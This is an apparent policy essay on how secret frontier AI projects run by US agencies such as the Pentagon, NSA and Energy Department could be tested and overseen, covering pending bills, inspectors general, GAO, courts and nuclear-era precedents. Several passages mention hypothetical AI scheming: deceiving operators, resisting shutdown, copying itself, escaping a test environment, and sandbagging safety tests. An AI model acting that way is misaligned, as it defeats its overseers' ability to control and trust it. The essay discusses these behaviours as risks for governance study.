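Few agencies can match the NSA's access and competence in cyber operations. Its staff have the clearances and secure networks, and they know what foreign hackers can do. But the benchmark measures only cyber skill, so it wouldn't catch a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens. It also doesn't test whether a model obeys its operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift from safety, in the sense of a model's own values and behaviour, towards security against outside attack. It adds that the order leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

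The NSA's weakness as a tester is its lack of independence. Its director answers to the defence secretary, so a review of a Pentagon model would be internal. The agency also hacks foreign computers, so a model it found dangerously good at hacking would also be useful to it. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA's intelligence work, has mixed duties as well. In October Trump made the current director, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar". Reuters describes the job as coordinating the effort to keep America's lead in AI, while DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton also leads a task force with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

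The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as third-party assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies because their government agreements restrict outside work.

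That is a good reason to trust them with a model from Google, but a reason to doubt them when the model comes from the Pentagon, which funds them. An assessor's independence depends on whose model it is testing, and almost every proposal for testing frontier AI assumes that the model belongs to a company.

### Stopping a company, and stopping an agency

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. This showed that the administration could stop a model without a licensing power. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and an online service used worldwide presumably can't comply without shutting out most of its users.

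Other companies were soon affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and it got clearance for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a statute. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It calls for Congress to grant a clear temporary power, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

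The government can therefore stop frontier models, at least those that companies sell, but it is doubtful that a safety review led it to do so in this case. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities, but that the evaluations had little influence. The outcome depended instead on a contest among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and David Sacks, the former AI czar. After the controls took effect, the treasury secretary and the chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

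If the Energy Department had trained Mythos on its own supercomputers for its own use, there would have been no foreign customers and so no export to control. The commerce secretary has no authority over the energy secretary, and a disagreement between them would go to the White House, which might be the project's main supporter. The measure also worked by cutting off public access, and an export ban doesn't stop internal use or a training run.

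Purchasing pressure would fail for a similar reason. It works only on sellers who want the government's money, and a department that builds its own model is not selling anything. Tillipman's main argument is that the voluntary framework will become compulsory through government contracts. An agency can make participation a condition of bidding or give participants a better score, and a main contractor can pass the same demand to its suppliers. FedRAMP began as guidance for cloud companies and became a practical requirement for selling to the government.

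The closest equivalent to the June controls is a presidential order, like the one in February that made agencies stop using Claude. But in a national project, the president also heads the government that sponsors the work.

### The Energy Department as examiner

In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that is stronger than the executive order. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require the energy secretary to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers of "advanced" systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights.

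A system counts as advanced if its training used more than 10^26 calculations. Running 30,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, a developer would need about 96 days to do that many. The threshold is easy to apply but will become outdated, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

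Developers that did not comply could not release their systems commercially and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for the hazards that Executive Order 14409 leaves out, including loss of control and "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system acting to deceive the people who design or operate it. Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and an update every year until the programme expired after seven years.

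This is stronger than anything CAISI or the NSA has, but it falls short of a safety review because developers must participate in the testing but don't have to pass it. If the department's testers found that a model deceived its operators in half of all trials, the company would receive a report on the risks, and the bill would still let it release the model.

It also comes late in a model's development. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the bill but faults it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill's definition of a developer mentions starting a training run, which might let the secretary ask questions earlier. But a system counts as "advanced" only after someone has trained it past the threshold, and the ban applies only to giving outsiders access.

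#### Would the bill cover a federal agency?

The bill probably doesn't cover federal agencies as developers. It defines a developer as "a person" who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but it doesn't define "person" and never mentions federal bodies. Courts generally presume that "person" excludes the government. The Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could use a procedure for challenging patents.

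The commerce requirement is a second obstacle, since a model that never leaves a classified network is not clearly for use in commerce. An agency that kept its model in-house would also not be deploying it under the bill, which defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

Contractors are harder to classify. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a company and therefore a legal person. If its scientists trained a large model for weapons research, a court might treat Triad as the developer but would still have to decide whether the model was for commerce. A firm that trained a model to sell to the Pentagon would fit the definition more clearly.

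Congress could fix the wording by naming federal agencies, as it did for air pollution in 1977. But fines would still do little to deter a public agency, and the energy secretary would have to enforce the law against themselves.

#### The sponsor's conflict

Even for companies' models, the department would not be a neutral examiner, because Genesis relies on contributions from some of the same companies.

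The bill adds another conflict of interest, perhaps unintentionally. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to develop options for managing it, including "potential nationalization". The Energy Department would be a leading candidate to run a nationalised project because of its laboratories and supercomputers, so it would be advising Congress on whether to put the department itself in charge of the technology.

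The case for the laboratories is nevertheless strong. Their scientists can test whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, which few others can lawfully investigate in detail because the correct answers are secret. The laboratories also have classified computers big enough to run a frontier model, which CAISI could not afford on its present budget. These advantages help explain why some lawmakers, according to Transformer, have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department. The lawmakers also worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth conflicts with safety.

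Moving CAISI to the Energy Department would replace a general bias towards business with an interest in one programme, Genesis. That might be reasonable for testing a chatbot that a company wants to sell, but it would be a bad change for testing a Genesis model, because the tester and the project would both answer to the Energy Secretary.

Laboratory scientists should run the difficult tests because they have the expertise, but that doesn't justify letting their department choose the questions, keep the only copy of the results or decide whether the results are good enough. An outside reviewer could handle the questions and results while the scientists did the measuring. The bill goes partway towards this division. The programme would arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations, but only "to the extent feasible", which the secretary would determine. Blind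 evaluations would make it harder for testers to go easy on their own department, because they wouldn't know whether a model came from it or from a company.

### Published standards and scattered testers

Tillipman develops this division of labour further. She considers it a mistake to base the decisive judgment on a classified NSA benchmark, since an agency that understands a threat well isn't necessarily the right one to run a standard that affects the market. Under her proposal, CAISI would publish a common method for testing frontier models, and government-accredited outside assessors would carry out the tests in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats through classified annexes. Prompts, attack methods and detailed scoring rules would stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to the test.

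She presents this as an answer to the worry that a single institution with early access to every powerful model could fall under someone's influence or attract thieves. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. Spreading the tests among several assessors limits what any one of them can leak or distort, but also gives thieves more targets.

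Tillipman wrote the proposal for models that companies sell to the government. If it were applied to a model that the government builds, its most valuable part would be the published standard. An agency that secretly sets its own threshold can lower it when a deadline approaches. If the threshold were public, the agency would have to miss it or change it in view of Congress, even if the test results stayed classified.

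The assessors would be in a weaker position because the sponsoring agency could decide that they had no "need to know". If the agency also chose and paid its assessor, it could look for a lenient one. CAISI could assign assessors at random and pay them from a separate budget, but it now lacks the money and the protection from the White House that it would need to do this.

Failing an assessment would also have to carry some penalty. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would make frontier companies hire a licensed independent auditor but would let them ignore the auditor's recommendations. A company that ignored them would at least risk lawsuits and lost customers if something went wrong, but a secret government project would risk neither unless the assessor could report its findings to someone outside the agency.

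## Inspectors general, auditors, Congress and the courts

A tester who found something alarming in a secret government model would need to tell somebody outside the project who could act on it. Under American law, that could be an inspector general, a congressional auditor, a congressional committee or a judge. These institutions long predate frontier AI, and they mostly look for waste, abuse and lawbreaking that have already happened, whereas a safety review has to take place before any harm occurs.

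### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks AI will make these overseers' work harder. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay introducing her book of the same name, she describes an agency's use of AI for secret work as one black box inside another. Classification hides the national security programme from the public, and usually even the AI model's programmers can't tell how it reached a particular answer.

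In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) warns that Congress could overlook the incidents that most deserve an investigation. Legislators may not know that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report that turned out to be wrong, or how much autonomy an autonomous weapon had when it failed.

For a safety reviewer, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity, because it can prevent the reviewer from running the model at all. Opacity affects everyone, including the officials who own the model, but a reviewer who can run it may still discover that it tries to copy itself to other machines, even if the reviewer doesn't understand why. Opacity causes more trouble once something has gone wrong, because auditors and judges usually want to know who broke which rule. An agency can reply that nobody could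 have predicted the model's behavior, and that claim is difficult to disprove.

### Inspectors general

Congress created the modern inspectors general in 1978. The president appoints those at the large departments, with the Senate's consent, and must by law disregard politics in choosing them. An inspector general works under the department's head, who is normally not allowed to stop an audit or investigation.

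An inspector general is entitled to the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. Inspectors general can't subpoena other federal agencies, but they can tell Congress when an official refuses a request. The Pentagon's inspector general can also compel witnesses to testify. If the contractor Triad trained a frontier model at Los Alamos, the Energy Department's inspector general could demand the test logs from both Triad and the department.

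Employees can also report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety" to an inspector general. When an inspector general finds a particularly serious problem, they report it immediately to the department's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. The head can add comments but can't withhold it. This is probably the fastest formal way for an official warning about a government model to reach people who don't work for the sponsor.

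Inspectors general can't stop work on a project themselves. The law forbids departments from giving them operating responsibilities, so that they never have to audit their own decisions. Approving a training run would probably count as an operating responsibility.

#### When a secretary can block an audit

The defence secretary has more control over an inspector general than most department heads do. The secretary can prohibit an audit or investigation that involves operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A secret frontier model could easily fall into one of these categories.

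If the defense secretary blocks an audit, the Pentagon's inspector general must inform congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons. This notice is a real safeguard, but two months could pass before Congress learned the reasons, and by then a large training run might be more than half finished. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence have similar powers to block audits. The 1978 law gives the energy secretary no such power, so an audit of Genesis has better legal protection than an audit of a Pentagon model.

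#### The January 2025 dismissals

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Trump gave no notice, and the only reason given in the emails was "changing priorities".

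Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

An inspector general who investigated a project the president valued would therefore have little job security. If the president followed the notice rule, Congress would at least have a month to object. When he didn't follow it, the dismissed officials won their case but did not get their jobs back.

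### The Government Accountability Office

GAO is more independent of the president because it is part of the legislative branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. The president nominates the comptroller general after a congressional commission recommends candidates, but can't dismiss them. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, so the next permanent head could serve into the 2040s.

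Federal agencies must give GAO the records it needs, and GAO can sue if they refuse, except over records that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies cooperate with some audits, but their rules keep GAO away from much of what the congressional intelligence committees oversee. GAO has audited nuclear-weapons programmes for decades, so it could examine a Genesis project at Livermore in detail, but it might never see a model the NSA had built for its own operations.

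So far, GAO's work on AI has mostly been about administration. In July 2025 it reported that the number of generative AI uses at a group of federal agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. In January 2026 it told several agencies, including the Pentagon, to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Neither review required GAO to decide whether a model was dangerous, and its auditors have little experience testing frontier models.

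Congress may assign GAO more work on AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office lists a GAO report on how well existing protections secure model weights. Another 2026 bill, from Sen. Blackburn's office, would have GAO identify AI risks and obstacles at federal agencies. Either report could reveal weaknesses in a government project, but GAO would study the field as a whole rather than assess a particular model before its next training run.

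GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. By its own count, agencies adopt roughly 70 to 75% of its recommendations within four years. That is a good record given this limit, but AI models change much faster than agencies adopt the recommendations.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Deeks also suggests an expert board for national security AI, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress made an independent agency in 2007 to review counterterrorism programmes. No more than three of the oversight board's five members can be from the same party, and members can read classified material. Patel considers this combination of independence and access critical.

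The board can only advise, but it has influenced policy. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a proper legal basis and should end, and Congress ended the programme the following year. The public was already debating the programme when the board reported, because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed it to the press. The board's expert judgment might have had much less effect if the programme had still been secret.

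In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican whose own term ended in January 2026. There is a wider legal dispute over when a president may remove members of such boards. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without a quorum it can't formally start new investigations. Until the president and the Senate fill the seats, the board can't do much, including on AI.

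A fully staffed board would still need a broader mandate. It reviews whether counterterrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties, so it could examine an AI system that searched Americans' messages, but it would have no obvious reason to check whether a spy could steal the system's weights. Patel adds that the board would need considerably more resources to cover national security AI.

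### Staff who report a danger

Outside bodies often depend on project insiders to tell them where to look. Most staff at the national laboratories work for contractors, and a federal law protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who supervise the contract, or the managers at the employee's own company who investigate misconduct. It doesn't cover leaks to newspapers.

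Suppose an engineer at Livermore discovers that a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests, reports it to the inspector general and loses their job. The inspector general would normally have 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency, which also sponsors the project, would then have 30 days to decide whether to order the contractor to reinstate the engineer. The engineer could go to court if the agency head ruled against them or made no decision.

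The wording of the law also fits AI risks poorly. In a 2010 case about a federal employee, an appeals court said that whether a danger is "substantial and specific" depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A model that might one day escape could threaten millions of people, but experts would disagree about the probability and nobody could say when it might happen. The law may therefore protect the engineer more reliably for reporting a broken fume cupboard than for warning about the model.

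Losing a security clearance can end a laboratory career even if nobody fires the employee. Federal law prohibits agencies from withdrawing clearances in retaliation, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) judges have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions. People who work on intelligence contracts fall under separate, narrower rules. GAO found in 2016 that the Energy Department had cited contractors for unlawful retaliation only twice in 20 years.

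Two proposals from 2026 would add some protection. One, described in Representative Trahan's summary, would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who report violations of federal AI law. It would entitle those employees to reinstatement and double back pay. This would help staff at OpenAI or Google, but staff on a federal project would gain little if federal AI law didn't apply to the government's own models.

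The other proposal is part of the House's defence bill for 2027. It would let soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at every level make protected disclosures about AI failures and weaknesses (Brown, 2026, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*). Under the draft, a person who reports in good faith would not suffer adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Brown warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope, because an agency that wants to punish a firm can usually find another reason.

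### What Congress can see

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, so they don't need security clearances, but their staff do. Agencies brief the relevant committees on classified work, so the armed services committees would hear about a Pentagon model and the intelligence committees about one at the NSA.

The Pentagon places its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which are closed even to people with Top Secret clearances unless officials admit them individually. It reports these programmes to the defence committees every year, but for a few, the defence secretary can waive the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. If the Pentagon ran a frontier AI project this way, about eight legislators would know of it, and they might have no adviser allowed to explain it to them.

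Congress also has little technical help. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and committees rely on small staffs to follow very large departments. Deeks lists thin staffing and limited expertise among the reasons congressional oversight falls short, and she doubts that members are always interested. Both parties tend to regard AI as essential to competing with China, so a legislator gains little by slowing an American project.

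The defence act for 2026 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, and requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and effectiveness of its AI, according to Lawfare. It also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's guide to the act. These provisions should give legislators more information, but the agencies would still do the assessments.

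### Control of the money

Congress's strongest power over a federal project is its control of public money. It can refuse to fund a project, or "fence" the money by withholding it until an agency meets a condition. The 2027 defence bill contains several examples.

The House version of the FY2027 NDAA would bar the Pentagon from building a new battleship until the navy secretary certified that the ship's planned weapons were technically mature. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* lists this provision and another that would withhold the defence secretary's travel budget until Congress received certain military orders. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) thinks both chambers are trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and notes that the Senate version contains many reporting requirements and travel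 restrictions.

Congress could use the battleship rule as a model for AI and forbid the Pentagon or the Energy Department to spend money on a training run above a certain size until someone had certified the safety case. The rule would work much better if that person, unlike the navy secretary, did not report to the head of the department.

Congress can more easily control a ship than an AI model by withholding funding, because a ship costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and has its own line in the budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the Pentagon. A $200 million AI agreement is around 0.02% of that, and an agency could pay for it from a general account for software or research. Congress has to know that a project exists before it can withhold its funding.

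Congress also has less control when somebody else pays. If Congress refused to fund a particular training run for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department might be able to do part of the work with the computing credits that companies have pledged. Congress could close this gap by applying its conditions to the use of government laboratories and staff as well as to federal money.

### What the 2026 bills would require of the government's own models

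Congress considered several ambitious AI bills in 2026, but most of their rules were written for companies. The most ambitious, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It also covers subjects such as education and jobs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In July they introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Unlike the summary of the earlier draft, the bill includes a power to stop work. The commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and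 the secretary could renew it. Violators could face fines of $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison.

#### The federal exception in the FRONTIER Act

This would be a real safety authority over companies, but it would probably not cover a model that a federal agency trained for itself.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading human control. But the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If no law restricts how the Pentagon trains its models, a dangerous training run is probably lawful, and the commerce secretary would have no catastrophic risk on which to base an order.

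Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act is limited to developers in interstate or foreign commerce, which may exclude a secret federal programme. Its heavier duties depend on revenue. A developer must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It needs a separately licensed assessor once those figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion. A federal department receives appropriations from Congress and has little revenue in the ordinary sense, so it might escape these duties even if it spent as much on AI as OpenAI.

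A company that trained a model for the Pentagon would have more difficulty escaping the bill's requirements. It could delay publishing its safety report on a confidential deployment, but it would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the day of deployment, so someone outside the Pentagon would have an account of the model's risks. Licensed assessors would also examine how the largest companies use their models internally. The bill would require the assessors to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but not of the government.

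#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A shorter bill from Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran would do more to keep Congress informed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department about serious problems within seven days. These include the theft of model weights and models that deceive their operators or resist being shut down. Developers would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from becoming disasters.

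If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the commerce secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The list includes the chairs of the intelligence committees but not of the armed services committees, which oversee the Pentagon.

The bill defines a developer as "any person or entity" that trains or substantially modifies a covered model. "Entity" might include a federal agency, but the bill doesn't specify this. A court could well decide that Congress would have been clearer if it had wanted to let the Commerce Department fine another department, such as the Pentagon, $2 million a day. Adding "including a federal agency" to the definition would settle the matter, as would requiring agencies to report directly to Congress rather than through another cabinet member.

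The bill went to the House energy and commerce committee in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no amendments.

#### The 2027 defence bill

The annual defence bill is more likely to become law, because Congress treats it as essential, and it is also the one that plainly covers the government's own AI. By mid-October the full House had passed one version and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

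The House Armed Services Committee wants a permanent Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to Brown, an incident would include any case where an AI system operated outside its approved limits, or caused or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. The programme would cover development and testing as well as use, so an engineer could report that a model had escaped its test environment even if the Pentagon had never deployed it.

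The reports would go to the official running the programme, whom the defence secretary would choose. They would help an honest Pentagon learn from its mistakes, but would be much less useful if the secretary were ignoring those mistakes, unless Congress or the inspector general also received the reports.

House Democrats say the bill also requires the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomy and AI. The new policies must set requirements for testing, approval, human involvement and auditability based on the level of risk, and must require quick retesting after systems change. This would be considerably better than approving a model only once when it changes every few weeks. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to use the defence bill to legislate on AI, and Nguyen wants it to write the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons into law once they are ready. The Pentagon could then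 not weaken those rules with another memo.

### Why the courts usually arrive late

A judge can order an agency to stop, which neither an inspector general nor GAO can do. Judge Lin blocked much of the government's action against Anthropic, for example. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could calculate its financial losses.

Federal courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, which means that the defendant has caused, or will imminently cause, them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a secret surveillance programme. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their own communications.

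Someone who feared a secret AI project might similarly be unable to prove that the model existed, let alone that it was about to injure them. They would have standing after an accident, but a lawsuit would then come too late to serve as a safety review.

#### A secret accident report

The government can also keep evidence out of court by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court approved this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a safety document. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the air force's accident report. The air force refused, claiming that releasing the report would endanger national security. The Court upheld the refusal without looking at it.

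The daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy of the report around 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it showed that the air force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. The families went back to court and lost, because the judges thought the air force might honestly have believed the report was sensitive.

Secrecy can be justified, because a foreign government could easily learn from a detailed report on an AI failure how to cause another one. But the people who know whether a document is dangerous to release are often those it would embarrass, and judges are reluctant to question them.

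#### When a judge can't tell whether an agency obeyed

Environmental law has occasionally forced the nuclear-weapons programme to change its plans, as it did with plutonium cores in 2024. The law works less well when the project itself is secret. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), residents wanted the US Navy to publish an environmental study of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. The navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there.

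The Supreme Court agreed that the law applied to the navy, which might have to prepare a secret study for its own use. But the court could not find out whether the navy was storing the weapons, so it could not decide whether the navy had obeyed the law. Congress could run into the same problem if it required agencies to prepare safety cases for secret models and relied on ordinary lawsuits to enforce the rule.

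The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which already handles secret evidence routinely, reviews government requests to conduct surveillance. Deeks expects its judges to ask about the data, design and error rates of AI systems used in those requests. Patel is less sure that they would do so unless Congress told them to. She also wants the court to look at AI when it reviews the rules for warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. That surveillance targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024.

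The surveillance court shows that judges can review classified evidence before the government acts. However, it usually hears only the government's side, and it handles only surveillance. Congress would have to create a similar court, or expand this one, before a judge could refuse permission for a training run.

### Why state laws mostly stop at the federal government

Since states generally can't regulate federal agencies without Congress's consent, the more difficult cases involve contractors at federal laboratories.

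In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court let Ohio give extra compensation to a worker injured at a federal nuclear plant because the plant's contractor had broken a state safety rule. Congress had clearly allowed states to apply their workers' compensation laws at federal sites. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a Washington law that made it easier for federal contractors' employees at the Hanford nuclear site to get compensation, because the law singled out the federal government's contractors and Congress had not clearly permitted that.

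A state therefore has some room to apply ordinary safety laws to a laboratory contractor, particularly if Congress has agreed. But it would probably lose in court if it wrote a special AI law for national laboratories.

The 2026 bills would reduce the states' role further. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws aimed at AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would block new state requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no time limit. State attorneys general could request some of the companies' reports and sue over violations. These powers might preserve a useful outside check on private developers, but they would provide almost no check on a federal developer.

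### Testing Deeks's remedies

Deeks would start with Congress, proposing a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the rules for covert action. Those rules require the president to approve a secret operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. A president who had to sign a document before a dangerous training run would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

Patel objects that such rules suit individual events. A covert operation has a beginning and an end, but an AI system that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations. Legislators would have to decide which recommendations they wanted to hear about, and might lack the expertise to understand them.

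This is a strong objection to notifying Congress about uses of AI, but a weaker one to notifying it about training. A frontier training run has a planned start date, a budget and a large number of reserved chips. Somebody also has to approve connecting a model to a weapon or a robotic laboratory. Congress could therefore ask for notice at a few such points without receiving a report every time an officer asks the model a question.

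She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. This could address the shortage of technical skill if the staff had access to the most secret programmes. Another proposal, an interagency process for reviewing high-risk AI tools, would involve more officials, but it is less helpful for checking a national project because they would all ultimately answer to the president.

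#### Companies, allies and employees as substitutes

In a 2020 article, Deeks suggested that when secrecy prevents the public from scrutinising a programme, "secrecy surrogates" who know about it can partly take the public's place. Besides the usual surrogates, such as congressional committees and inspectors general, she included technology companies, foreign allies and local governments. These groups often have something the government needs, which gives them some bargaining power.

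Employees have occasionally used this power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

Patel doubts that AI companies will act as a check, because they have promoted military AI enthusiastically and complain that regulation would slow innovation. Anthropic did object, but the Pentagon's response supports much of Patel's pessimism. A company's objection is more likely to work when the government has no other supplier.

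Allies can withhold things that are harder to replace, such as intelligence and military bases. If Britain refused to share data with an American system it considered unsafe, the Pentagon might have to take the objection seriously. But allies see only the systems that the United States shows them, and it could choose not to show them a frontier model.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a simpler way to get information out. She argues that officials who review companies' frontier models should have to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report on their work. If they kept failing, their authority could expire unless Congress renewed it. Applied to a government project, this rule would make a failure to report a reason to stop the work, even if outsiders had not yet discovered a problem.

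For a secret federal project to train a frontier model, the four tests come out as follows.

| Body | Independence | Access | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Partial: the president can dismiss them | Broad, but the defence secretary can block some audits | Strong on audits and investigations, weak on frontier AI | Can warn Congress but can't stop work |
| GAO | Strong: it belongs to Congress | Broad, except for much intelligence work | Strong on federal programmes, limited on testing models | Can only recommend |
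| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Weak since the 2025 removals | Can see classified counterterrorism work | Strong on privacy, and needs more AI staff | Can only advise, and needs a quorum |
| Congressional committees | Strong in law, though party loyalty can weaken it | Sometimes limited to a few members | Limited by small staffs | Can propose laws and withhold money, usually slowly |
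| Federal courts | Strong: judges serve for life | Limited by standing and state secrets | Can appoint experts | Can order a halt if a case gets that far |
| State governments | Strong | Very little | Varies by state | Very little unless Congress consents |

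## How earlier secret programmes were reviewed

The American government has run dangerous programmes in secret since the 1940s and has tried several ways of having them checked. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project's own physicists judged whether a bomb could ignite the air. Later, Congress and several presidents set up regulators, advisory boards and ethics panels to review nuclear energy and secret experiments on people. A few of these reviewers could stop the work. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for a reviewer to have that power and also be independent of the president.

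### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and weapons plants. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and gave the AEC the conflicting jobs of encouraging nuclear power and deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to license.

In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised in June that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission kept the advice private and issued a construction permit two months later.

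The AEC reasoned that the companies could settle the open questions during construction, since they would need another licence before operating. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961. But the companies had spent years building by then, and a refusal would have been far more expensive than in 1956. The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted, though no significant radiation escaped.

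Congress responded to the permit in 1957 by establishing the expert panel in law and requiring it to publish its advice on reactor applications, but the panel still couldn't refuse a permit.

In the early 1970s, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules. Some complained that the officials in charge of developing reactors also controlled the money for safety research and preferred to spend it on breeder reactors. By this time many people distrusted the commission's safety judgments, including the sound ones, which was a problem for both the nuclear industry and the public.

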